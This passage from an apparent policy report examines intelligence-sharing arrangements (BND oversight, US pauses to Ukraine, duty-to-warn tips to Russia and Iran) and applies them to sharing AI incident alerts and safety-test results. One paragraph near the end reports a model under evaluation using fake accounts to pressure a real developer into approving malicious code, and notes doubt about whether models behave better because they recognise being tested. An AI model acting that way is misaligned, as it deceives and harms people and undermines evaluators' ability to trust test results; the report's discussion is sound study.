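Still, the third-party rule was only part of the problem. German law, as Graulich understood it, gave foreign governments no right to privacy, so overseers with the full list might have found a breach of the memorandum but no illegal surveillance of European ministries. The BND was also spying on friendly countries for its own purposes. In late 2013 it deleted about 2,800 of its own selectors for such targets and kept the deletion secret for almost two years, although no foreign supplier had asked for secrecy. A service may therefore be able to avoid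 scrutiny even when it can't cite the third-party rule.

The practical solution is for the agreement itself to define the oversight body as part of the recipient, not as a third party, so that the recipient can show it the supplier's information without asking for consent. The agreement should name the body, require its members to have security clearance and follow the same handling rules as the recipient, and specify what they may report to others. The Canadian–Korean treaty does something similar for individuals with a security clearance. In an exchange of AI incident reports, the named body might be a court or an auditor that checks how a government institute uses what it receives.

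The parties need to agree on this before they share anything. In 2016 Germany sought consent after the information had arrived and a scandal had begun, when the United States had the most reason to refuse. However, a clause cannot force a supplier to keep sharing as much. German judges can require the BND to seek new terms, but a foreign service that dislikes them can send less, and the council would find it hard to tell.

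## Washington and its partners, 2025–2026: intelligence cut off and intelligence withheld

In October 2026 Russian ballistic missiles hit Kyiv on three successive days without the American warnings the city relies on. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy later said that the United States had interrupted its intelligence sharing, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied it. Ukraine could see that information was missing but could not prove why. Germany's new overseers might face the same problem if a foreign service sent less.

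A year earlier, partners had held information back from the United States. The heads of the Dutch intelligence services said they had become more selective about what they told Washington, Colombia's president announced a suspension of intelligence sharing, and Britain reportedly stopped passing on the positions of suspected drug boats. These governments worried about what the Americans would do with the information. Washington, by contrast, wanted to change what Ukraine did, both when it cut off intelligence in March 2025 and when it made its threats in October 2026.

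### The announced pause of March 2025

Zelenskyy and President Donald Trump quarrelled in the Oval Office on 28 February 2025 over how to end the war with Russia. Trump froze military aid a few days later, and on 5 March the United States stopped sharing intelligence, according to Kyiv Independent's *‘We will adapt’ — Ukraine’s soldiers say after US intel cut*. American officials described the pauses as a warning about the consequences of not cooperating with Trump's peace plan, according to Euromaidan Press' *US intelligence sharing freeze deprives Ukraine of Russian strikes warning, NYT reports*. Trump's envoy for Ukraine, Keith Kellogg, said the Ukrainians had brought the pause on themselves. None of the reasons American officials gave concerned how Ukraine handled secrets.

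American officials acknowledged the pause, but its scope was much less clear. According to the Daily Herald's *US pauses sharing intelligence Ukraine uses for strikes on Russia*, it covered "major portions" of the exchange, including the targeting data Ukraine used to fire American weapons and its own long-range drones into Russia. Unnamed officials told the New York Times that it also affected warnings of incoming drones and missiles. Meduza (2025) reports that Valeriy Kondratiuk, a former head of Ukraine's military intelligence, said everything from the US Defense Department, mostly satellite imagery, had stopped. He did not consider this critical because European companies also have satellites, though not all of them focus on military movements.

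Washington also barred its allies from passing American intelligence to Kyiv, two officials told the Financial Times, according to the Kyiv Independent. The newspaper's sources still expected countries with assets inside Ukraine to keep passing on some information. An unnamed Ukrainian official had told Bloomberg that sharing was continuing. The third-party rule gives a supplier the power to impose such a ban, and Washington had also used that power against New Zealand.

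In the first days, Ukrainian soldiers reported little effect at the front, but officials and experts expected cities and infrastructure to suffer more. In Defense One's *Even a brief pause in the flow of US arms and intel* (2025), a Ukrainian military official said the pause would affect planning and operations. These accounts are compatible, because going a few days without new pictures of an ammunition depot does limited harm, while a missed missile warning can kill people immediately. The Kyiv Independent cites a Politico estimate that 80% of Ukraine's intelligence came from abroad, mostly from the United States, so a long pause would have been far more serious.

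The pause in intelligence sharing ended after six days. American and Ukrainian delegations met in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, on 11 March. In a joint statement, Ukraine said it was ready to accept an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire if Russia did the same, and the United States said it would immediately lift the pause and resume military aid.

The leverage appears to have worked, since Washington made a clear demand and promptly rewarded Ukraine for meeting it. The intelligence pause alone does not explain Ukraine's shift, because Zelenskyy had already called the Oval Office quarrel regrettable and offered to negotiate on 4 March, after the aid freeze but before the pause. Russia did not accept the ceasefire, so the pressure changed Ukraine's position but did not stop the war. Both governments also learned that Washington could withhold intelligence as leverage again.

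### The threats of October 2026

By autumn 2026, Ukraine was attacking Russian oil refineries while Trump was arranging to import Russian diesel. His envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner warned Ukrainian negotiators in Miami that Ukraine could lose access to American intelligence if the attacks continued. A Ukrainian official gave this account to Axios, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. warned Ukraine on intelligence sharing over refinery strikes at Miami talks* (2026).

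On 11 October Trump announced a ceasefire covering energy sites. Ukrainian officials told Rushton (2026, *US threatens to cut intel sharing with Ukraine*) that nobody had informed them beforehand, and Russia struck a power plant in Kharkiv within hours. American officials then telephoned senior Ukrainian commanders and, according to one Ukrainian official, threatened to stop both intelligence sharing and the scheme through which European countries buy American weapons for Ukraine.

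Most of the details come from anonymous sources, but two named Ukrainians confirmed the threats. Pavlo Palisa, who oversees military affairs in the president's office, told the Financial Times that he had received such threats. Zelenskyy told the American broadcaster PBS on 13 October that Washington had threatened to stop sharing intelligence because of the refinery strikes but had not yet done so, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Zelenskyy confirms Washington threatened to halt intelligence sharing* (2026).

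### The missing warnings

Missiles had hit Kyiv the evening before that interview. Ukraine's air force said it had received no information about the launch and had detected the missiles only in flight, so it could not issue its highest alert in time. More strikes on 13 October, again without advance warning, killed three people. On the night of 14 October, the first strike also came without warning, but partners warned of the next three waves. This sequence comes from The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. threatens to halt intelligence sharing if Ukraine continues striking Russian refineries* (2026).

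At first Zelenskyy complained about "partners" without naming the United States. Trump told reporters, "we are sharing intel." A senior Ukrainian official said Kyiv had heard the lapse described as a "failure", which suggested an accident, according to *Zelenskyy says Ukraine received no intelligence from partners about missiles* (Arhirova and Spike, 2026). But some anonymous sources said Washington might have held back warnings of attacks that killed six people and cut power to 600,000, according to *U.S. may have withheld warnings to Ukraine of Russian strikes* (CBS News, 2026).

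Zelenskyy's account then changed. In an interview NBC broadcast on 18 October, he said the United States had interrupted the sharing for three days and later "de-blocked" it, according to KSL's *US resumes intelligence-sharing with Ukraine after pause, Zelenskiy says*. "Now it works," he added, and thanked the Americans.

Rubio replied the next day that "there has been no pause," according to AFP's *Rubio says no pause in US intel sharing with Ukraine* (2026). He acknowledged that a software problem had affected the warning system several days earlier. By then there was also a dispute over another attack on Kyiv that morning. One journalist's sources said that no warning had come, while several channels that monitor the attacks said the Americans had sent one in time. Rubio said he did not know exactly what had happened, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Rubio cannot confirm whether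 Ukraine missed U.S. warning before Kyiv strike* (2026).

### Why an undeclared pause is so hard to prove

Kyiv cannot tell a deliberate pause from a software fault by the missing warnings alone, because missiles arrive without warning in both cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone puts the chance of a secret cut-off that week at 10% and the chance of a fault this serious at 2%. If either would have stopped the warnings, the odds of a deliberate pause are 10 to 2, or about 83%. Someone who started with only a 1% chance of a secret cut-off, and the same 2% for a fault, would end with odds of 1 to 2, or about 33%. Three days without warnings do not settle the disagreement, since a single order or a single fault could explain all three.

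The circumstantial evidence is mixed. The warnings failed within days of a threat to cut them off, which is a striking coincidence if the cause was a fault. But Washington had reportedly threatened to stop *all* intelligence if the strikes continued, and a source told the Washington Post on 14 October that it had not done so, at least not in full. Missile warnings are an odd place to begin a partial cut, because they play no part in an attack on a refinery and their absence could kill civilians. However, Ukraine would notice their loss soonest, which makes them an effective choice for a government that wants to apply pressure.

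The two sides' statements may contradict each other less than they seem to. Rubio repeated Trump's assertion that he had ordered no change, according to *Рубіо назвав «обурливою» заяву про те, що США навмисно не попередили Україну* by Радіо Свобода, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. That could still be true if a lower-ranking official had stopped the warnings, and Ukrainian officials did blame the Pentagon, according to Livingstone (2026), *Ukrainian officials blame Pentagon for withholding life-saving intel from Kyiv*. "No pause" might also mean that most of the exchange continued.

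The United States probably holds better evidence. The system's logs could show whether it generated warnings and failed to send them. If other countries receive the same warnings, their records would show whether their warnings stopped at the same time as Ukraine's. Ukraine can't demand any of this evidence, and it has little reason to press its accusation against a supplier it still needs. Zelenskyy's thanks on NBC may reflect that need more than what happened.

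The threats and the missing warnings are well established. A deliberate pause is plausible, but nobody has publicly proved it.

A better-designed link would have left less to argue about. The supplier could send an automatic test message every few minutes so that the recipient would learn of a failure before the next attack, and both sides would keep a record of the messages. The supplier would also have to report any interruption within an hour and give its cause. A notification channel for AI incidents needs the same test messages because it would carry perhaps a few alerts a year and could otherwise fail for months before anybody noticed.

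### What Britain, the Netherlands and Colombia held back

In September 2025 American forces began destroying boats in the Caribbean and killing people on board. The administration said the boats were carrying drugs. The US Coast Guard had previously stopped such boats and detained their crews, helped by intelligence that Britain gathered in the region. On 11 November CNN reported, citing anonymous sources, that Britain had stopped sharing information about suspected drug boats more than a month earlier. The sources said that Britain considered the strikes illegal and did not want to be complicit in them. The British government declined to comment on intelligence matters, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the report false.

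The legal worry comes from Article 16 of the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. A state that helps another commit an unlawful act can share responsibility for it if the helper knows the circumstances and the act would also be unlawful if the helper did it. Before September, a British report of a boat's position would probably have led to an arrest. Afterwards it might lead to a missile strike, and British officials could hardly claim they had not foreseen that.

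Instead of withholding its reports on the boats, Britain could have kept supplying them on condition that the Americans used them only for arrests. CNN's sources said that Canada had taken roughly this approach, telling Washington that it did not want its intelligence used to choose targets for the strikes. But such a purpose limit is weak when one party cannot see how the other uses the information, as the BND found at Bad Aibling. American forces cannot forget where a boat is once they have been told, and a supplier would struggle to show which report led to which strike.

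The Dutch case is better documented. In October 2025 the heads of the civilian and military intelligence services, Erik Akerboom and Peter Reesink, told the newspaper de Volkskrant in a joint interview that they now decided case by case what to share with the Americans and sometimes no longer shared information. They were alert to the risk that their intelligence would be politicised or contribute to human rights violations. They said cooperation with the American services was still good. They did not say what they had withheld, so the interview establishes that the policy changed but not by how much.

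Colombia, by contrast, announced a broad suspension and then narrowed it. On 11 November President Gustavo Petro publicly ordered his security forces to suspend communications with American security agencies for as long as the strikes on boats continued. Within days, his ministers said cooperation against drug trafficking would go on. Petro's remaining condition, something like a purpose limit, was that the Americans not use Colombian information to violate human rights.

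A complete halt to the exchange would have hurt Colombia as well as the United States, because Colombian police depend on American help against the same traffickers. Petro's first order was also broader than his objection, because it covered information that had no connection with boats.

The game in the first section can include this reason for holding back. There, the cost of sending a report was *c* = *d* + *qL*, the handling cost plus the expected loss from a leak. Now let *u* be the chance that the recipient uses the report in a way the sender considers unlawful, and *H* the harm to the sender if it does. The cost becomes

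*c* = *d* + *qL* + *uH*.

With the earlier values, *d* + *qL* = 4. If *u* = 0.3 and *H* = 20, *uH* adds 6, bringing the total to 10, and sharing stops being worthwhile however much the sender values the future. Better safes and stricter clearances do not help, because they reduce *q* but not *u*. But *u* is high only for reports on one subject, so Britain could stop sending boat positions and still exchange everything else.

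### Pressure and self-protection

The five cases differ in what officials confirmed and in how much of the exchange stopped.

| Case | Confirmed on the record | Anonymous or disputed | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States towards Ukraine, March 2025 | The pause, the pressure behind it and its end | Which kinds of intelligence stopped | Broad |
| United States towards Ukraine, October 2026 | The threat, by Ukrainian officials; a software problem, by Rubio | Whether anyone withheld warnings deliberately | Apparently partial |
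| Britain towards the United States, 2025 | Nothing | The halt and the legal reason for it | Suspected drug boats |
| Netherlands towards the United States, 2025 | Greater selectivity, case by case | What the services held back | Unknown |
| Colombia towards the United States, November 2025 | The suspension and the later clarification | How much sharing actually stopped | First broad, then conditional |

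A government that cuts off intelligence to pressure a partner normally has to tell the partner its demands and the consequences of refusing. It gains from cutting something the partner badly needs, even if it is unrelated to the dispute. A government that wants to protect itself can stop sharing quietly, withhold only the information that troubles it, and achieve its aim even if the recipient changes nothing. Keeping quiet also avoids a public quarrel, which may be why London never confirmed CNN's report. An undeclared cut can still be used as pressure if the supplier has already threatened the partner privately, and the supplier can then deny responsibility for the consequences.

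The Trump administration's argument about Ukraine implies that a state that supplies intelligence as a favour may stop when the recipient acts against its interests. Trump wrote that the refinery strikes were seriously hurting diesel markets, including the American one, and accused Zelenskyy of not wanting to end the war. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pointed out that Ukraine receives American intelligence and munitions while Russia does not, and said the war must end in a negotiated settlement. He did not answer directly when asked several times whether Washington regards Ukraine as an ally.

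Part of this argument closely resembles Britain's. If London can refuse to help with strikes on boats, Washington can refuse to help with strikes on refineries. That would justify withholding targeting data for refineries, which contributes directly to the attacks, but not a warning that a missile is about to hit Kyiv, which contributes nothing to them. A useful way to tell self-protection from pressure is to ask whether the withheld information would have helped the recipient do what the supplier objects to. The pause of March 2025 mostly fails this test, because Washington's complaint was about negotiations and the pause covered much more than any particular use of the intelligence.

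The administration also rejected the premise for withholding intelligence about boats. It maintained that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, several of which it had designated as terrorist organisations, and that the strikes were lawful and protected Americans from deadly drugs. Many international lawyers disagreed. But withholding intelligence has a drawback even if the government doing it is right about the law, because the Coast Guard could have used the same reports to make arrests.

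### Partners look for alternatives

Each use of intelligence as leverage gives other partners a reason to depend on it less. Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026), a September analysis by a Washington think tank, finds that American allies are reassessing their intelligence needs and vulnerabilities and moving towards greater autonomy. It warns that the United States could lose its place in the global networks it built. The October dispute can only have strengthened the move towards autonomy. Ukraine is already pursuing European alternatives to American air defences and the Starlink satellite network, according to Euronews' *Marco Rubio denies there was any pause in US intelligence sharing* (2026).

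Partners become less dependent on American intelligence slowly and unevenly, though. Ukraine could buy some satellite pictures from European companies in 2025, but in October 2026 Zelenskyy said that although several countries sent intelligence, Ukraine relied on the United States for information about ballistic missile launches. A partner that starts by replacing the intelligence that is easiest to replace still depends on the United States for the kinds whose loss would do the most harm. It may also have less to offer in return if it spends its money duplicating what the Americans collect.

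Some gaps in American intelligence sharing are not meant to pressure or signal to a foreign government. Banco and Landay (2026) reported for Reuters in November that sharing had also slowed, and at times stopped, between US agencies and with Congress (*Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*).

An agreement could reduce the damage by treating warnings of immediate danger separately. Either side could still suspend targeting data, assessments or raw material, but would promise to keep sending warnings and to report any interruption at once. Similarly, an AI developer would have to send a brief alert to a victim whose systems were under attack, even if the victim was a rival it had stopped sending evaluation results. The promise would be hard to enforce against a much stronger partner, but that partner could no longer excuse a missing warning as part of an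 ordinary pause.

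## Terrorism warnings from the United States to Russia and Iran

Ukraine receives American missile warnings as a partner, but American officials said early in 2024 that they had also warned two adversaries, Russia and Iran, each about an Islamic State plot on its soil. Both attacks still took place. American agencies sent the warnings under their own "duty to warn" policy. No pact governed them, and neither government owed anything in return.

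### What Directive 191 requires

American agencies began to put more emphasis on sharing threat warnings after al-Qaeda bombed two US embassies in East Africa in 1998, killing mostly Kenyans, according to an Associated Press explainer in Newsday (2024). In July 2015 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, formalized the practice in Intelligence Community Directive 191. *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (Federation of American Scientists, 2015) sets out the directive's main terms.

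The duty applies when an agency has "credible and specific" information that someone is about to kill, seriously injure or kidnap a person or group. Threats to buildings and businesses also count, and the victims need not be American. The agency must warn either the intended victims or whoever is responsible for protecting them. It cannot contact everyone who might attend a concert in Moscow, for example, so in practice it warns the government of the country where the crowd is threatened, even if that government is hostile.

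The agency that holds the information decides whether to give a warning. A senior officer reviews the threat, and the agency consults others, such as the FBI, on how best to deliver the warning, according to records requests attached to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amended Complaint* (2019). Agencies that disagree can refer the dispute to the director of national intelligence. They must also record what they did, including any reasons for not giving a warning.

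An agency may waive the duty if a warning would "unduly endanger" American personnel, sources, methods or operations, or those of foreign intelligence partners. It also need not warn victims who already know of the threat, who are at risk only because they are taking part in an armed conflict, or whom it reasonably believes to be terrorists, drug traffickers or violent criminals. The exception for sources and methods is the broadest, since almost any secret report could expose a source.

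Outsiders cannot easily tell how often agencies use these exceptions. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, the Knight Institute and the Committee to Protect Journalists sued for records showing whether American agencies had known of the danger and warned him. The State Department said the United States had no advance knowledge. The CIA, FBI and NSA would neither confirm nor deny having such records, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted this response in *Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University v. Central Intelligence Agency*.

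FAS found no statute or court precedent that compelled the agencies to adopt the duty to warn. Congress has since built on the duty in a statute that concerns plots against US persons, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3374*. The duty to warn Russians and Iranians still rests on a policy that Washington could withdraw.

### Removing the source from the warning

The directive requires agencies to warn in time "while protecting sources and methods". They do this by writing a sanitised report called a tearline, named after the line where a reader could tear the page to separate the shareable text below it. The Department of Homeland Security's *Duty to Warn* (2018) is an internal instruction that the department released with most of its text blacked out. It has separate headings for deciding whether a threat meets the threshold, producing the tearline, communicating it, and handling urgent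 threats.

Suppose an agency intercepts a call in which two militants discuss attacking a concert hall. The full report would identify the phones, quote the speakers and perhaps reveal how the agency broke their encryption. In the tearline, the agency might disclose only that the group plans to attack the hall within days. The agency can also choose a messenger who reveals little, and the directive allows it to deliver the warning anonymously.

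Sanitising a report matters more with an adversary than with an ally. In the first section's game, a report's cost was *c* = *d* + *qL*, where *d* is the cost of handling, *q* the chance of a leak and *L* the loss if one occurs. The sender may be hiding its source from the adversary itself, so *q* is effectively 1 as soon as the adversary reads the report. With *d* = 1 and *L* = 30, *c* is 31 for the full report. If sanitising reduces *L* to 1, *c* falls to 2.

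### The St Petersburg tip of 2017

On 17 December 2017, Putin called Trump to thank him for a CIA tip. The Kremlin said the tip had led the Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's domestic security agency, to a group planning to bomb St Petersburg's Kazan Cathedral and other crowded places. The Moscow Times' *CIA Helped Russia Foil Terror Plot, Kremlin Thanks Trump* (2017) reports that the FSB announced on 15 December that it was holding seven suspected Islamic State members who had planned a suicide attack for the following day.

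Putin also promised that Russia would pass on any information about threats to the United States, as it had before, according to MPR News' *Kremlin says Putin thanked Trump for CIA tip on bombings* (2017). He thanked Trump again two years later, after the FSB used American information to detain two Russians suspected of planning New Year attacks in St Petersburg, according to SBS's *Vladimir Putin thanks Donald Trump for tip*.

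The evidence that the CIA's 2017 tip prevented an attack comes from the Kremlin and the White House, which both wanted to show that they could work together. Still, a government that distrusts Washington has little reason to falsely credit the CIA. The Kremlin said the information was enough to find and detain the suspects. Such a tip is easier to check than most, because the police can watch the suspects and search their homes for explosives.

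### Kerman, January 2024

On 3 January 2024, two suicide bombers killed 95 people in Kerman, Iran, at a ceremony for Qassem Soleimani, a general the United States had killed in a drone strike four years earlier. The Islamic State claimed responsibility. Three weeks later, an American official said Washington had privately warned Iran that ISIS-K, the group's Afghan branch, was preparing an attack, according to The Independent's *US warned Iran that ISIS-K was preparing attack*. CBS News reported that the warning was sent a week before the bombing and was based on "actionable" intelligence.

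Iran denied receiving any warning, according to the Institute for the Study of War and Critical Threats Project's *Iran Update* (2024). The United States and Iran have no diplomatic relations, and the official did not explain how the warning was sent, so outsiders cannot determine whether Iran received it.

They also cannot judge how useful the warning was. The Jerusalem Post reported that the information should have been enough to prevent the attack or at least reduce casualties. But the American official's statement mentioned only "a terrorist threat within Iranian borders". If the warning was no more specific, Iranian police would have had to guard the whole country, although a large ceremony for Soleimani was an obvious target.

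### Crocus City Hall, March 2024

The warning to Russia is better documented. On 6 March the CIA's Moscow station privately told Russian officials about an ISIS-K plot, according to *Why Russia’s Vast Security Services Fell Short on Deadly Attack* (2024), a news article distributed by MCAC, a Maryland state intelligence centre. The next day the US embassy publicly warned that extremists had "imminent plans to target large gatherings in Moscow, to include concerts" and advised Americans to avoid such events for 48 hours.

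Those 48 hours passed without an attack. On 19 March Putin publicly dismissed the Western warnings as "outright blackmail" meant to "intimidate and destabilize our society". Three days later gunmen attacked Crocus City Hall, a concert venue outside Moscow. They killed 150 people, according to Mediapool's *Руски съд наложи доживотни присъди на 15 от 19 обвиняеми за нападението* (2026), a Bulgarian report on the Russian trial. Earlier reports put the toll at 143 or 144.

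American and Russian accounts differ on what the private warning contained. According to MCAC's *U.S. Intelligence Warning to Moscow Named Specific Target of Attack*, American officials said it named Crocus City Hall as a possible target but suggested an attack within days. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024) reported that the Russian state news agency TASS acknowledged that Russia had received American information but called it "general". The officials who said the warning named the hall were anonymous, and the White House confirmed only a warning about a planned attack in Moscow, according to a Washington Post report in the Sun Journal.

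The American account is more convincing because even the embassy's public alert named the city and the type of event. Russia may have a better complaint about the timing, since the attack came 15 days after the alert.

Putin's speech also does not prove that the FSB ignored the private message. He was attacking public statements, and the FSB could have investigated the threat even while he mocked it. But the Associated Press found little sign that Russia had acted to prevent the attack, and Putin's words are unlikely to have encouraged officials to take visible precautions.

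Afterwards the Kremlin accused Ukraine and the West of organising the massacre. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Crocus City Hall Concert Attack* (2024) argued that Russian leaders treated the warning as "proof" of American involvement. The evidence points to the Islamic State, which claimed the attack. In September 2026 a US court sentenced Mohammad Sharifullah, who had coached the gunmen on their weapons for ISIS-K, to 20 years in prison, according to The Insider's *U.S. sentences militant who instructed terrorists in Moscow’s 2024 Crocus City Hall* (2026).

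### Why adversaries send warnings at all

After the Crocus attack, White House spokesman John Kirby said there would be no security assistance between the United States and Russia. He could defend the warning without defending cooperation with Russia because the duty to warn applies only in narrow circumstances. Helping an enemy's police stop a massacre is much easier to justify at home than sending them regular intelligence. A standing rule also spares officials from debating each time whether Moscow or Tehran deserves a warning.

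In the first section's game, each party shared because it expected future reports in return. A warning can make sense without any return if the sender wants to prevent the attack. If the sender values prevention at *a*, it should send the warning when *a* is greater than the cost *c*, however little it cares about the future relationship. For the sanitised report, where *c* is 2, an *a* of 3 is enough. The American official who described the Kerman warning gave a motive of this kind, the wish to spare innocent people.

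Adversaries that share warnings may still hope for something in return. In 2011, six years before the CIA helped Russia, the FSB told American officials that Tamerlan Tsarnaev, a US resident, followed extremist groups. The officials concluded that he posed no threat in the United States, and in 2013 he and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon. A US government review later found that officials had not followed up the warning adequately. Still, neither government made its next warning conditional on receiving one, so the warnings could continue through a bad year for relations.

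### Why receivers do not act

Former CIA officers quoted by ClearanceJobs (2024) said Russian officials practise "mirror analysis", judging a message by what their own services would have meant by it. The FSB had itself used someone who claimed to have information about the Boston bombers to lure a CIA officer to a meeting, then arrested the officer. John Sipher, a retired CIA officer, thought the Russians might have assumed the Crocus warning was bad information too.

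This suspicion can greatly reduce how much a warning changes Russian officials' beliefs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they see a 5% chance of a real plot in a given fortnight and believe Washington would warn them of 90% of real plots. If they think there is only a 1% chance that Washington would send a warning when there was no plot, a warning raises their estimate of the chance of a plot to 83%. If they put the chance of such a false warning at 20%, the same warning raises their estimate to only 19%.

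Even a 19% probability would justify extra guards at one named hall, though perhaps not cancelling every concert in Moscow. A specific warning is therefore useful even to a receiver who doubts it, because the receiver can respond with limited precautions. But the details that make the warning specific may also expose the source.

Removing the source also makes a warning harder to check, even between allies. American officials could not independently verify several Israeli warnings that Iran planned to assassinate Trump, according to Arab News' *US could not verify Israeli warnings of Iran plots against Trump* (2026). An ally can at least ask follow-up questions through regular contacts, whereas Iran had no embassy in Washington through which to ask them.

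The receiver also had no agreed procedure to follow. The Cipher Brief, a security publication, argues that correct warnings often fail because organisations punish people who act on a false alarm and do not rehearse their response. Two adversaries could agree in advance on who receives a warning, how quickly that person acknowledges it and which questions the sender will answer. They could also require the sender to renew or withdraw a warning when it expires. Under such a rule, Moscow would have known after the 48 hours in March 2024 whether Washington still considered the threat live.

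They might also agree on when either side may reveal that it sent a warning. American officials publicised the Kerman warning within weeks of the bombing, which made Iran's government look incompetent and gave it a reason to deny having received one. A receiver that expects a warning to be publicised in this way may suspect that the sender is issuing it to avoid blame later.

### Warning about one's own failure

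In all these cases, the United States was reporting someone else's plot. It risked exposing a source, but it did not have to admit any wrongdoing. An AI developer reporting a breach by its own agents would be incriminating itself. If it could waive the duty to warn whenever a warning endangered its own operations, it would have an excuse to stay silent in almost every case.

Sanitising the report would not solve this. A tearline hides how the sender knows about the threat, which the victim usually does not need to know. A developer would also want to hide who caused the threat, which Hugging Face spent days trying to find out. The directive would not have covered that breach either, because nobody faced death, serious injury or kidnapping. When Clapper issued the directive, emptywheel's blog post *How Does Duty to Warn Extend to Cyberattacks?* (2015) asked how it would apply to such attacks.

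Terrorism warnings are a closer comparison when a government learns that criminals are about to misuse another country's AI model. The AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 could carry such a warning, and the sender would not have to admit any fault of its own.

An AI alert can also be easier to verify than a warning about a bombing. If the alert lists the stolen credentials and the times when an agent used them, the victim can check its own logs for the same activity within minutes. The victim can then cancel the credentials without trusting the sender or even knowing who the sender is.

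## Allied governments: sharing AI test results between national institutes

Washington could warn Moscow and Tehran about bomb plots without an agreement, because a warning is a single message about someone else's plans. Two governments that want to test the same AI model need to share more, including methods, staff, and results that the developer may want to keep secret. On 1 April 2024, the British science minister, Michelle Donelan, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding on joint testing, the first agreement between two governments on AI safety.

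### What the memorandum borrowed from intelligence sharing

Press reports said the memorandum was modelled on the partnership between GCHQ and the NSA, the British and American signals intelligence agencies. SiliconANGLE (2024) attributed the comparison to Donelan, who had spoken to the Financial Times, but she doesn't mention either agency in any of the published quotations from that interview.

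The two arrangements do have some things in common. According to *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the UK government's summary of the memorandum, the two countries' AI safety institutes intended to develop shared methods for testing models, explore staff exchanges and share information "across the breadth of their activities". GCHQ and the NSA also share methods and post staff to each other. The British institute drew on experts from the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, for its early cybersecurity tests.

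The signals agencies share by default, whereas the institutes only "intend to" share, and only as far as national laws and their contracts allow. The summary contains no third-party rule, no limit on how the recipient may use information, no duty to report a leak and no notice period for leaving. The full text may include some of these, since the summary covers only "key elements".

The signals agencies' agreement excluded outsiders, but the memorandum commits both governments to seek similar partnerships with other countries. Having more partners is good for sharing testing methods, which improve when more people check them, but it makes sharing the results of tests on unreleased models riskier.

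### How the institutes get models to test

The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. Stan (2026) notes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the British institute tests unreleased models only because the leading developers let it. The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

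The companies therefore have much of the power that a state would have under originator control. Because the memorandum makes sharing subject to contracts, a company can bar one institute from telling the other what it learned. The institutes can freely exchange their own methods and general lessons, but they can share details of an unreleased model only if the developer's terms allow it. Those terms are largely secret, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what they prohibit.

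The institutes also have a reason to be cautious even where a contract is vague. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that an institute that shares a company's secrets too widely may lose that company's trust. The company could then withhold information, and the institute could do little about it if it lacked legal powers or didn't know what to ask for.

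Governments may worry about regulation as well as leaks. When the American institute became CAISI, the Commerce Department gave it the additional task of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. If Britain used a shared test result to penalise an American company, Washington would have a reason to share less. An agreement to use shared results only for safety work could prevent this, but a regulator would then have to find its own evidence of a danger its government already knew about.

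### The joint test of OpenAI's o1

Under the memorandum, the institutes planned at least one joint test on a publicly available model. They soon went further and tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In December 2024 they published their findings on o1's abilities in cybersecurity, biology, and software and AI development. Each institute ran its own tests and compared o1 with earlier models.

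One American test used 40 public cybersecurity challenges. The model solved 45% of them, including three cryptography challenges that no other model had solved, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

If two institutes test the same model separately, each is more likely to notice when the other's report leaves out a serious finding than if they only swap finished reports. This matters because sharing was hard to sustain in the first section's game when a partner could withhold something unnoticed. The institutes can also see whether a result depends on one team's method.

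A government test can also cause an incident. During a British institute's evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic and the institute agreed that this was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being tested. An agreement between institutes should therefore require them to report incidents caused by their own tests to the people affected and to partners running similar tests.

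### The international network and the risk of leaks

In November 2024 the two institutes and their counterparts from eight other members, including the European Union, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, held the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They committed to sharing research, test results and technical tools "as appropriate".

The institutes' joint exercises have mainly been about how to test. In the first, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download, on its general knowledge, its ability to work in several languages, and whether it kept to the facts in a supplied text. They learned that small differences in method could change the results. A later exercise, reported in July 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity.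 In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops "safety" and describes the exercises fairly well.

Thurnherr sees three benefits for Britain and the United States in sharing with the network. Common standards would spare developers conflicting demands and make it harder for them to move to the country with the weakest rules. Openness would help other governments trust the two countries with the best access to frontier developers. Other institutes could take on some of the research, although Thurnherr warns that too little duplication might leave everyone relying on the same mistaken method.

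The main danger in sharing is a leak. A test result can reveal a promising line of research to a competitor, and someone could use a detailed testing method to draw dangerous abilities out of a model. Thurnherr therefore asks whether information may contain a company's secrets and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security. If the answer to either question is clearly yes, the information goes in the most restricted tier.

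| Thurnherr's tier | Examples | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Testing standards and software; definitions of an AI incident; lessons on running an institute | Share by default |
| "Gray area" | Early research; risk forecasts; detailed testing methods; results shared after a model's release | Decide case by case |
| "High trust" | Reports of cyber incidents at frontier developers; results shared before release; unreleased models; trade secrets | Keep from the network by default; perhaps share with a trusted ally |

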